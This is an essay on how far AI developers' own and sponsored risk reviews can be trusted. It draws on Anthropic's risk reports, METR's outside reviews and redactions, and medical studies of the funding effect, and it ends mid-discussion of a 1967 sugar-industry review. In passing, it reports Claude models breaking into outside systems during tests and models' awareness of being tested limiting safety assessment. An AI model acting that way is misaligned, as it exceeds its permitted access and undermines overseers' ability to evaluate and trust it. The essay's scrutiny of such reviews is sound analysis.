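# How much weight AI developers' own and sponsored risk reviews deserve

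## What are developers' risk reviews, and who relies on them?

AI developers, the companies that train AI models, publish a great deal about how dangerous their models are. They write much of it themselves, but they also pay outsiders to write on the subject and occasionally invite an outsider to check their own work. A risk review is a document that gathers evidence about the risks of an AI model, or of a kind of model, and draws a conclusion from it. Most of the reviews discussed below concern large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and most concern catastrophic risks. A model might help somebody make a biological weapon, act against the wishes of the people who run it (which the field calls misalignment), or speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind.

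Developers use the conclusions of their risk reviews when they decide whether to release a model and when they argue with lawmakers. Investors hear a less precise version of these conclusions. The reviews differ considerably in who writes them and who controls the text.

### Four forms of review

The most familiar kind of developer risk review is a survey of published research led by the developer's own staff. For example, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely, and concluded that the language models of the time added little to what the internet already offered. Three of its thirteen authors, including the first and last named, worked at Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and a fourth worked at Mistral AI, another developer. The other nine came from universities and the Ada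 Lovelace Institute, a British research body, so it is only partly an industry paper, but Cohere lists it among its own research on its page for the paper.

A sponsored review comes from outsiders whom a developer pays, wholly or partly. The only sign of the payment may be a line at the back. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues thank Anthropic "for financial support for initial research that led to this independent report". The risk they discuss is unusual because the possible victims include the AI systems themselves. They argue that within about a decade some systems may realistically become conscious, or able to pursue goals in a morally relevant way, and that companies could then mistreat beings that matter. They also discuss the opposite risk, that people will make sacrifices for machines that have no interests.

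Long and colleagues also disclose other ties. They note in a footnote that one of the ten authors, Kyle Fish, joined Anthropic in autumn 2024 after doing his part of the work. In the acknowledgements, they thank Sam Bowman, whom they identify as a safety research lead at Anthropic, for feedback or discussion. None of this shows that the sponsor shaped the conclusion, which is hardly convenient for the sponsor. Long and colleagues conclude that AI companies, including their sponsor, have a duty to start assessing their systems and preparing policies.

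Developers also write risk reports, which argue how large the risks from their own models are. Anthropic published its first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. The report presented the exercise as practice for obligations that might later arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's self-imposed safety rules. Anthropic is to report every three to six months on its threat models, evidence, safeguards and past decisions under the 2026 version of that policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi.

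Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, covers February to July, and raises the company's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts. The misalignment part is a series of numbered claims, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through one by one. Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. It also claims that the misbehaviour it knows about will do little expected harm, that severe misbehaviour across many situations would probably have become apparent, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the rest. The low rating follows only if these claims hold, and Anthropic concedes that several later ones would fail if the first did.

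A risk report differs from a system card, which a developer publishes when it launches a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report does not have to accompany a launch. Anthropic's August report covered several models, including two that the company had no plans to release widely.

In an outside review, someone independent of the developer judges its risk report, usually using some non-public material. Most examples so far come from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR (2026) examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which the company argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic gave the reviewers additional non-public material. In the updated version of their *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*,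 the reviewers stated that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

| Form and example | Who writes | Who pays | Who can stop or cut publication | What the reader can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review led by a developer's staff (Peppin and colleagues) | Three Cohere authors, one from Mistral AI, nine from elsewhere | The paper names no funder; Cohere employs the first and last authors | The paper states no terms | The argument and the published studies behind it, but no account of the search |
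| Sponsored review (Long and colleagues) | Ten authors, mostly at universities and the research group Eleos AI | Anthropic, for the initial research | The authors state no terms; they call the report independent | The argument, its sources and the funding line, but no sum |
| Risk report (Anthropic, August 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company's case, minus redactions and most of the underlying data |
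| Outside review (METR on Anthropic's February 2026 report) | METR | METR's donors; developers supply access and free use of models | METR publishes the review; Anthropic decides what to cut from the report under review | METR's verdict and reasons, but not everything METR saw |

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its work, while using the model access that developers provide.

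Redaction, the removal of material from a document before publication, explains much of the last column. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it removed some text because it would help people misuse models, and some because it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. An internal team and METR could read the removed passages, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. METR's reviewers again had access to unredacted text in March 2026, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Members of the public can read only the redacted version and have to rely on what the reviewers say about the rest.

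### Terms for judging a review

A systematic review is a literature review that states how its authors searched for studies and chose which to include, so that others can repeat the process. A narrative review has no such rules, and its authors assess the research they already know or come across. Peppin and colleagues wrote a narrative review. They set out each proposed route to harm, summarise the research on it and give an assessment, but do not say how they found the research. Readers can look up every study they cite, but would have to do their own search to find any they missed or left out. Such gaps matter more when there is little research. Their comparison of experiments on language models and attack planning has four entries, so a single missing study could change the overall result.

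The omission may be innocent. Selective citation means citing studies because of what they found, so that the cited studies differ from the evidence as a whole. The funding effect is the tendency of research to favour whoever paid for it. Anyone alleging either has to demonstrate the pattern, because an author's employer or a line in the acknowledgements is not enough to establish it.

Such a line does establish a conflict of interest, which exists when someone who must judge fairly also stands to gain from one answer. Having a conflict doesn't mean that someone has done anything wrong. A judge assigned her brother's lawsuit has one before she hears any evidence, and would still have one if she ruled impeccably. Fish's footnote likewise discloses a relationship, and readers still have to examine the argument. In the Cohere-led paper, two authors used a footnote for a different tie, declaring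 the work unrelated to their involvement in the European Union's code of practice on AI. People with conflicts can be right, and they are often the most knowledgeable people on technical questions.

Much of the evidence in risk reviews concerns uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. In an experiment that Peppin and colleagues describe, researchers at the RAND Corporation randomly gave some groups the internet and a language model and others the internet alone, had them plan a biological attack, and scored the plans. If every group had been given the model, the researchers could have found that the plans were alarming but not whether the model made them so.

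Developers connect such results to action through capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards or report more. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, but by August 2026 it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the same report, Anthropic said that its models may give such actors significant uplift but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. Two readers who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold if one used the old wording and the other used the new.

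Finally, outside reviews differ from independent assessments. In an independent assessment, an outsider makes their own case about a risk, using evidence they chose or requested. In an outside review, the developer chooses the question and makes the argument, and the reviewer judges whether it holds up. A reviewer can find an argument weak without having an alternative estimate. METR did something closer to an independent assessment between August and October 2026, when its staff studied internal data and interviewed employees at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as in the preceding period, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR drew its own conclusion, but it depended on Anthropic for access.

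Anthropic's August report included another kind of review, written by Claude, the company's own model. This is not an outside review by the definition above. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect company directors, may request a review from outsiders, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for that report.

### What the conclusions are used for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company delayed the general release of its Mythos class of models because of the risk. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. In the meantime it offered them to selected partners for defensive work. In the same statement, which thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei attributed Claude's strict biological filters partly to worrying results in uplift trials. He was answering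 a critic and had reason to pick flattering cases, and he named no particular report as the cause of the delay. Still, the delay is evident from the dates, and he estimates that Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months because of it. Developers can also release a model with a reassuring conclusion about its risks. In the system card for its o1 models, which Peppin and colleagues quote, OpenAI rated the biological risk as limited because novices would still lack laboratory skills.

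Reviews are also used to argue both for and against regulation. Peppin and colleagues advise policymakers against "relying on or mandating" assessments that lack rigour, and they call thresholds based on computing power impractical for specialised biological tools. The White House had used such thresholds in an executive order. Long and colleagues, by contrast, favour having outside auditors, and eventually government regulators, oversee the treatment of AI systems. Knowing that a developer wrote or paid for a review is therefore not enough to tell which side it supports.

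Anthropic gave a brief risk conclusion to members of Congress, who have the power to regulate it. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, the company wrote to legislators that the incidents were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. This account comes from Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

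Risk reviews are less closely linked to what developers tell investors. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic says it believes that building trustworthy AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it", as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company also presents the offering as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These statements offer reassurance about the company's character, but they do not cite a risk report's rating. The same filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, though securities rules oblige every company to list them. After closely reading selected parts of the filing, thezvi still thought that Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company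 (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

### The developer's evidence and the developer's gain

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that Anthropic's expected value of more than $1 trillion depends on the continued spread of its technology. The company can sell a model once it finds the model safe enough, but a finding that the model is unsafe can delay its release by months, as happened with Mythos. Companies in many other industries have the same conflict of interest when they study their own products, but outsiders can often buy the product and repeat the study. Outsiders can test a released AI model, but they can't see unreleased models, the training data or the records of what models did inside the company unless the developer shows them.

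The likelihood ratio of a report is how much more probable that report is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would publish a rating of "low" in 90 cases out of 100 when the risk is low, and in 10 out of 100 when it is high. The ratio is 9, and a reader who started at even odds should be 90% confident that the risk is low. If the developer would instead publish "low" in 60 of the 100 high-risk cases, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the same reader should be only 60% confident, even though the report is identical. How often a developer would rate a high risk as "low" depends on its incentives, its honesty and its ability to find its own mistakes, and most of the evidence needed to estimate this is inside the company.

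The August report moderately reassured Thezvi, on the stated condition that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public text cannot check that condition. Anthropic cannot check everything either, and told investors that its models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

Letting outsiders review a developer's work helps, up to a point. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that outsiders struggle to judge the speed of AI progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies, and that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions about that speed. He also wrote, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, "We redacted a lot". METR's account, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung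 der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives in German translation, is that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that redactions had been made and freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

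## Do reviews reach different conclusions when an interested party pays?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where many reviews often cover the same subject. A researcher can collect all the reviews of one treatment, sort them by who paid or by the authors' ties to companies, and compare their conclusions. Reviewers writing at about the same time have the same published studies to draw on, so if one group consistently reaches more favorable conclusions, something other than the evidence probably explains the difference.

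### Sweeteners, mammograms and methylphenidate

In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016) made this comparison for reviews of artificially sweetened drinks. Scientists disagreed about whether these drinks help people control their weight or cause them to gain it. Mandrioli and colleagues searched five databases and identified 31 reviews published between 1978 and 2014.

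Two assessors recorded each review's results (what its evidence showed) separately from its conclusions (how the reviewers interpreted that evidence). They called the results favourable only if, in every population covered, most studies found that people who drank diet drinks weighed less than people who drank sugary ones, or no more than people who drank water. They called the conclusions favourable if the reviewers wrote that diet drinks lowered weight or left it unchanged, attributed an apparent weight gain to poor studies, or found the evidence inconclusive. The counts by funder were as follows.

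| Who paid for the review | Reviews | Favourable results | Unfavourable results | Unclear results | Favourable conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of artificial sweeteners | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Competitors (the sugar and water industries) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Government or non-profit bodies | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| No funding disclosed | 13 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

All four reviews that sweetener makers paid for had favourable conclusions, compared with 15 of the 23 reviews with no declared industry sponsor, so sponsored reviews were about one and a half times as likely to favour the product. The gap was much wider for results, which were favourable in three of the four sponsored reviews and one of the other 23.

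Authors' financial ties made more difference to the reviews' conclusions than the sponsor did. Mandrioli and colleagues looked for ties in regulators' declarations, the authors' other papers and their CVs, rather than relying on what authors disclosed. Of the 31 reviews, 22 had at least one author with financial ties to the food and drink industry. Thirteen of those 22 had not disclosed the ties, and 18 had favourable conclusions.

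Mandrioli and colleagues write in the abstract and main text that four of the other nine reviews had favourable conclusions, but their table shows one. Only the table's figure fits the overall total of 19 favourable reviews and produces the printed ratio of 7.36; four would give a ratio of about 1.8. The correct comparison is almost certainly 18 of 22 against one of nine, which makes the finding stronger than the abstract suggests.

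Five reviews reached favourable conclusions despite unfavourable results. All five had authors with industry ties but no industry sponsor, so a reader who checked only the funding statement would have missed those ties. Another nine reviews by authors with industry ties reached favourable conclusions, but their results were too confused or incomplete for the assessors to classify.

*Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* (Raichand, Dunn and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern for a medical procedure. Raichand and colleagues collected 50 systematic reviews, published between 2000 and 2015, of whether healthy women should have routine breast X-rays. Some reviews covered several age groups, so there were 59 conclusions. Raichand and colleagues called a conclusion favourable if the reviewers wrote, for example, that the benefits outweighed the harms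 or that the harms were inconsequential.

Six of the eight reviews whose authors declared a financial interest reached favourable conclusions, compared with ten of the 32 whose authors declared none and nine of the 19 with no statement about financial interests. All these reviews described how their authors had searched for studies, so stating the search method does not by itself remove the difference.

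Snellman, Carlberg and Olsson (2023), in *Conflict of interest and risk of bias in systematic reviews on methylphenidate*, compared the quality of reviews, not their conclusions. They found 44 systematic reviews of methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and searched the web for authors' recent ties to companies selling treatments for the disorder. They found ties in 23 reviews, and in eight of these the authors had declared no conflict.

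They then rated each review's risk of bias, which is the danger that flaws in its methods distorted its findings. Six of 22 reviews with ties had a low risk of bias, compared with one of 21 without. If anything, the authors with ties had worked more carefully, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Failure to disclose a tie may be a better warning sign than the tie itself. Among reviews with ties, authors had not disclosed them in one of the six at low risk of bias and seven of the 16 at high risk.

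Mandrioli and colleagues found no difference in quality either. They rated the risk of bias as high in 18 of 22 reviews by authors with ties and in eight of nine by authors without. But nearly all the sweetener reviews were poor (only two of the 31 had two people selecting the studies), so a difference would have been hard to detect. Raichand and colleagues used no formal quality checklist, but they compared basic features, such as whether reviewers had pooled the data statistically, and found no significant link with the conclusions. On this evidence, readers can't rely on a check of the methods to reveal a slanted conclusion.

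### Wider surveys of the funding effect

*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared reviews' conclusions with their quality and their authors' affiliations. Mandrioli and colleagues list tobacco among the fields in which research and reviews tend to favour an industry sponsor.

In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies like these for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews for medicine. They linked conflicts to favourable conclusions but were uncertain whether conflicts were also linked to the reviews' results. This fits the five sweetener reviews that drew favourable conclusions from unfavourable results. They suggest that doctors and patients mainly use reviews without conflicts and, if there are none, treat the conclusions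 sceptically and examine the methods.

Most AI risk reviews are narrative reviews. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a separate survey in the British Medical Journal, covered narrative reviews along with clinical guidelines, committee reports and opinion pieces. Documents by people with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device, and the data were reasonably compatible with values from 1.09 to 1.44 (the 95% confidence interval). This estimate comes from 21 studies and is much smaller than the sweetener figures. It is probably a better guide to the typical size of the effect, though confounding limits it too.

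A review can also be biased because the studies it summarises are biased. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* describes a 2012 Cochrane review that pooled 48 studies of sponsorship and found that industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely as other research to report a positive outcome. Risk of bias did not differ between the two groups in that review either. One possible explanation was that some industry-funded researchers drew conclusions their data did not justify.

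The 2017 update covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and found similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. But six of 11 studies in surgical fields found no link between sponsorship and positive outcomes.

The amount of industry money may matter too. Among the most cited industry-sponsored trials of 2019 to 2022, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding (*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*). Both groups received industry money, so these figures can't show how independent trials would have turned out.

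Nutrition research has shown larger differences. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a study of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid than when industry had paid nothing. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry had an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding.

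### Problems with the inference

The most striking numbers come from very small samples. The finding that sweetener makers' reviews were 17 times as likely to have favourable results is based on four sponsored reviews and 23 others, only one of which had favourable results. Its confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 127. When Mandrioli and colleagues left out the 13 reviews with no disclosed funding, the gap in conclusions narrowed to four of four against seven of ten and was no longer statistically significant. In the mammography study, if two of the six favourable conclusions by authors with declared interests had not been favourable, the proportion would have dropped from 75% to 50%.

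Raichand and colleagues also made at least one statistical error. For women aged 50 to 69, they estimate that the odds of a favourable conclusion were 0.06 times as high when the authors had declared no financial interest, but their confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.56, doesn't include that estimate. The underlying counts, two favourable conclusions out of ten against eight out of ten, do give 0.06, so the lower limit is probably a misprint. The group with eight favourable conclusions also combines four cases in which authors declared an interest with six in which they made no statement, and the authors in some of those six may have had no interest.

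Profession could also explain the mammography result. Clinicians reached favourable conclusions in 12 of 19 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for other authors, most of whom worked in public health or statistics. A cancer doctor might favour screening after years of treating tumours that were found late, and might also be more likely than a statistician to receive fees from a company that makes screening equipment. Raichand and colleagues report that favourable conclusions were also more common among authors with financial interests, but only eight conclusions came from authors who declared an interest, too few to separate the two influences reliably.

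The results also depend on what counts as favourable. Mandrioli and colleagues counted "inconclusive" as favourable because it is consistent with diet drinks causing no weight gain. That is defensible when a company is defending a product already on sale, but it also groups cautious authors who found the evidence too weak with enthusiasts. The assessors had to interpret the wording of each review, and Mandrioli and colleagues do not report hiding the funder or authors from them. Snellman and colleagues were more careful. The two people who searched for financial ties did not know what the authors had declared, and the one who also rated the reviews waited at least three months before doing so.

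Studies that rely on declared conflicts also have the problem that scrupulous authors declare more. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews*, a 2025 study of reviews covering six common diagnoses, reports that in 2019 authors declared personal financial conflicts in 50% of Cochrane's reviews and 16% of those in other journals. Cochrane's authors are unlikely to have conflicts three times as often, and may simply face stricter questions. If so, many of the reviews that such studies count as free of conflicts have undeclared ones.

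Studies of the funding effect measure disagreement between groups of reviewers, but they don't show which group is right. If diet drinks really do help people lose weight, the authors with ties were correct and most of the independent ones were wrong. Mandrioli and colleagues write that financial interests "introduced a bias", but a comparison of this kind can't establish that. Sponsors might also choose researchers who already agree with them, in which case nobody would change their mind because of the money, but readers would still come across more favourable reviews.

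The reviews funded by competitors are the best evidence against innocent explanations. All four concluded that diet drinks were linked to weight gain, while the other 18 reviews by authors with industry ties were all favourable to diet drinks. If companies simply paid for better research, or if experts with industry experience understood diet drinks better than outsiders did, the reviews funded by the sugar industry should have agreed with those funded by sweetener makers. Mandrioli and colleagues cite a similar pattern from medicine, where company-sponsored direct comparisons of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, tended to favour the sponsor's own drug, even though two rival drugs can't each be better than the other.

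Four reviews is a very small sample, but they suggest that readers should ask which answer would benefit the payer. A reader of the sweetener literature who knew only that industry money was involved would have learned very little from that.

### Company money in AI research

Researchers have examined how common company funding is in AI research, whom its recipients cite and what they study. The studies described here don't test whether company-funded papers reach different conclusions about risk.

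*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) has the largest count, covering 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language and gave rise to chatbots. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of the papers. That proportion stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still more than a third in 2024. Only 2.68% of the papers came entirely from company authors, so company authors typically collaborated with a university.

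Bosten and Kleinberg treat every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, even when the company has little reason to care what the paper concludes. A Google engineer's paper on parsing Finnish verbs would count. But they could not see grants, shares or consulting work that authors left off the title page. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which published the papers in its conferences and journals, does not require authors to disclose conflicts. Bosten and Kleinberg propose adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form.

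*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. About 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 had industry funding, defined as money from any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, so the category is broader than the "Big Tech" of the title. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and ten for papers with none. However, funding explains little of the variation in citations, apparently less than 2%. Gnewuch and Ruas report 13.3%, but they seem to have misread a correlation of 0.133 as a percentage.

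Gnewuch and Ruas's claim of "greater insularity" is also weaker than it sounds. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers 2% more often than average, but papers with public or charitable funding favoured their own group more strongly, as did unfunded papers. People who work on similar problems cite one another. The study did not examine what the cited papers had found, so its data can't show selective citation.

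They also cite earlier research on a subject closer to risk reviews. It found that 59% of papers on ethical and social questions in leading AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. If that is typical, most papers on the subjects where independence matters most have an author with such ties.

Company money may influence which questions researchers study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from five AI companies with papers from six American universities, 9,439 in all, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to risks that arise once people use AI products, such as misinformation, medical errors and manipulation. About 4% of company papers dealt with these subjects, compared with 6% of university papers.

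That overall difference is small, but the gaps on particular topics are larger. After adjusting for shared authorship, the universities produced about 2.3 papers for every company paper. They published 53 papers on misinformation, so at that ratio the companies would have published about 23, but they published eight. On medical uses, the companies published nine papers, when the same ratio would again give about 23. On accuracy, which includes false statements and coding mistakes, they published 24 papers, about twice as many as expected. Companies have a commercial reason to study inaccuracy because it annoys customers.

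Keyword searches are crude, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which discuss risks such as persuasion. They also found that safety and reliability made up 16% of company research and only 12% of university research, so companies don't avoid safety in general. They object that companies concentrate on testing and training models before release, and on hypothetical dangers from highly capable systems, at the expense of harm to present-day users. If so, company funding has produced more research on catastrophic risk relative to everyday harm, which one wouldn't expect from an industry trying to suppress the subject. Even a fair reviewer can only summarise existing studies, so reviews would reflect this imbalance.

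Undisclosed ties have also been a problem in the debate over AI policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors arguing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to far-reaching rules. Casper and colleagues write that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others included co-founders of AI and data companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. Future regulation might affect all these firms.

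The only response that Casper and colleagues record is a note, added to the article in October 2024, that several authors had affiliations besides the university ones listed and that the article reflected their personal views. The note did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues reasonably object that a policymaker might have read the article differently with that information. However, they don't show that the ties affected the argument, which 12 other authors also signed, and they argue for the opposing view, that governments should not wait for so much evidence. Still, the article could easily have named the companies in one sentence.

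### Do the medical findings apply to AI risk reviews?

The main argument for applying the medical findings to AI risk reviews is that the funding effect does not seem to depend on anything peculiar to medicine. Mandrioli and colleagues cite evidence of it in drug trials, surgical procedures, tobacco research and animal experiments. In all these fields, authors have some freedom in choosing and describing evidence, and someone with money prefers one answer. People who write AI risk reviews have at least as much freedom, especially when they follow no stated search rules, as in the Cohere-led review of biological risk.

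Bosten and Kleinberg add that language researchers, like medical researchers, need expensive resources that companies control. A university team that depends on a developer for computing power or access to a model could lose them by offending the developer, even if the developer pays it nothing. Medicine has stronger customs of disclosure, yet Mandrioli and colleagues found undisclosed ties in 42% of the sweetener reviews. Language research is unlikely to do better, because its main conferences don't require conflict-of-interest statements.

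The main argument against applying this evidence to AI is that a developer's interest is harder to identify. A sweetener company benefits when a review finds its sweetener harmless. An AI developer also benefits from a reassuring review when it wants to release a model, but an alarming review may advertise how powerful the model is, or support rules that small rivals would struggle to meet. Sponsored reviews do not always play down the danger, as the AI welfare review that Anthropic helped to fund shows. The competitor-funded sweetener reviews show that funding can push conclusions in either direction, but they are a useful guide only when the reader knows what the funder wants.

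If clinicians favour mammography partly because they know more about it, discounting their reviews throws away information. The same could be true of a developer's employees, who know its models from the inside. They could also have taken jobs in AI safety because they already feared the technology, which would push their conclusions the opposite way from their employer's need to sell it.

A study could partly settle this by comparing AI risk reviews by who paid for them. The researchers would need to choose a narrow question, such as whether current language models help novices make biological weapons, and publish their search and coding rules in advance. They would have to compare reviews written within a few months of one another, because a reassuring review from 2024 and an alarming one from 2026 could both be accurate about the models available at the time. Coders who did not know who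 wrote or funded each review would record the results of the studies it covers separately from its conclusions.

Inconclusive reviews should have their own category. In medicine such a review tends to favour the company, but in AI it can work for or against the developer, which might release a model because nobody has shown that it is dangerous, or tighten its safeguards because nobody has ruled the danger out. The researchers would also have to look for undisclosed ties, record each author's profession, and group reviews by whether the funder was the developer, a competitor, a charity concerned about AI risk or a government.

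Finding enough reviews would be hard. If 80% of developer-funded reviews and 50% of other reviews were reassuring, a study would need about 39 reviews in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding authors without industry ties might be even harder. Casper and colleagues reproduce research showing that a large majority of computer science academics have at some point worked for Big Tech or received its money.

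Until someone does such a study, the medical numbers are a poor basis for estimating the size of any funding effect in AI. They range from 1.26 to 17 even within medicine, and the largest come from a handful of reviews. The gap between results and conclusions is more likely to apply to AI, because it arises from how authors interpret and describe evidence in any field. Cochrane prefers reviews without conflicts of interest, but these are often unavailable for AI because developers hold so much of the evidence. Readers can still follow its second-best advice, starting by comparing a review's conclusion with the studies it cites.

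## How can a review mislead without saying anything false?

A review can be biased even when every sentence in it is accurate, because the reviewer chooses which question to ask, which studies to use and how hard to look for faults in each. Readers who compare the review's conclusion with the studies it cites will catch misreporting, but they will learn much less about those earlier choices.

### Choosing the question

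Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether an AI model makes biological attacks more likely. The reviewer could ask whether the model tells novices anything they couldn't find online, or whether it helps trained biologists finish difficult work sooner. The answer could be "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. A reviewer who investigates only novices and then writes that the model adds little biological risk has misled readers without getting a fact wrong.

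A review can also mislead through how it defines its thresholds. Anthropic reported both that its models might give significant uplift and that they had not crossed its newer capability threshold. Someone who heard only the second statement would have a different idea of the risk.

Narrow framing is fairly easy to detect because the question usually appears in the review. The warning sign is a conclusion that covers more people, tasks or models than the question did.

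### Finding and selecting studies

A reviewer can miss studies innocently, because some of the evidence on AI risk is in system cards, blog posts and government reports, which a search of academic databases may not find. Readers can work out where else to look if a review lists the databases, search terms and dates it used, but the Cohere-led review of biological risk doesn't include such a list.

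Rules for excluding studies can sound rigorous and still favour one side. A reviewer might reasonably accept only randomised experiments, but if most of the alarming results come from experts probing a model for dangerous abilities, that rule excludes those results. Reviewers can best guard against this by publishing the rule before they read the results. If they didn't, readers can check whether they applied the rule evenly or made an exception for a non-randomised study with a welcome result.

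A review can mislead through its choice of which studies to cite. Suppose ten teams independently test a model that really does give uplift, but their experiments are small, so each has a 30% chance of missing the effect. There is a 62% chance that at least three teams will find nothing. A reviewer who wants a reassuring answer can then cite three null results and one positive result, and describe all four correctly. Readers will see 75% null results, although the expected share across all ten experiments is 30%.

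The effect on a reader's beliefs could be even larger. Suppose each experiment has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model gives no uplift. A reader who thought the four cited studies were all the evidence would calculate that three null results and one positive were about 2.3 times as probable if the model gave no uplift as if it did. If the full set contained three null results and seven positives, a reader who saw all ten would have almost no doubt that the model gave uplift, because the chance of seven or more false alarms is less than one in ten million.

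Someone who picked four of those ten studies at random would get all three null results only once in 30 tries. To make that calculation, a reader has to find the other six studies, and should then compare the quality of all ten. If the three null experiments were much better than the rest, the reviewer was right to give them more space.

Selection can also exaggerate a danger. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* examined citations in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and found that researchers were 1.5 times as likely to cite a paper that concluded the chemical was harmful as one that did not.

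### Judging the studies: sugar and heart disease

Because every study has faults, a reviewer can mislead readers with fair criticisms by listing the faults of unwelcome studies and leaving out similar faults in the others. The best-known accusation of this kind concerns a 1967 review of diet and heart disease in the New England Journal of Medicine by three Harvard nutrition researchers, Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare.

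*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) reports, from internal documents of the Sugar Research Foundation, that this industry body paid for a review of the dietary causes of heart disease. The foundation set the review's objective, contributed articles for it to include and received drafts. The published review did not disclose the foundation's funding or role. The review's authors singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar.

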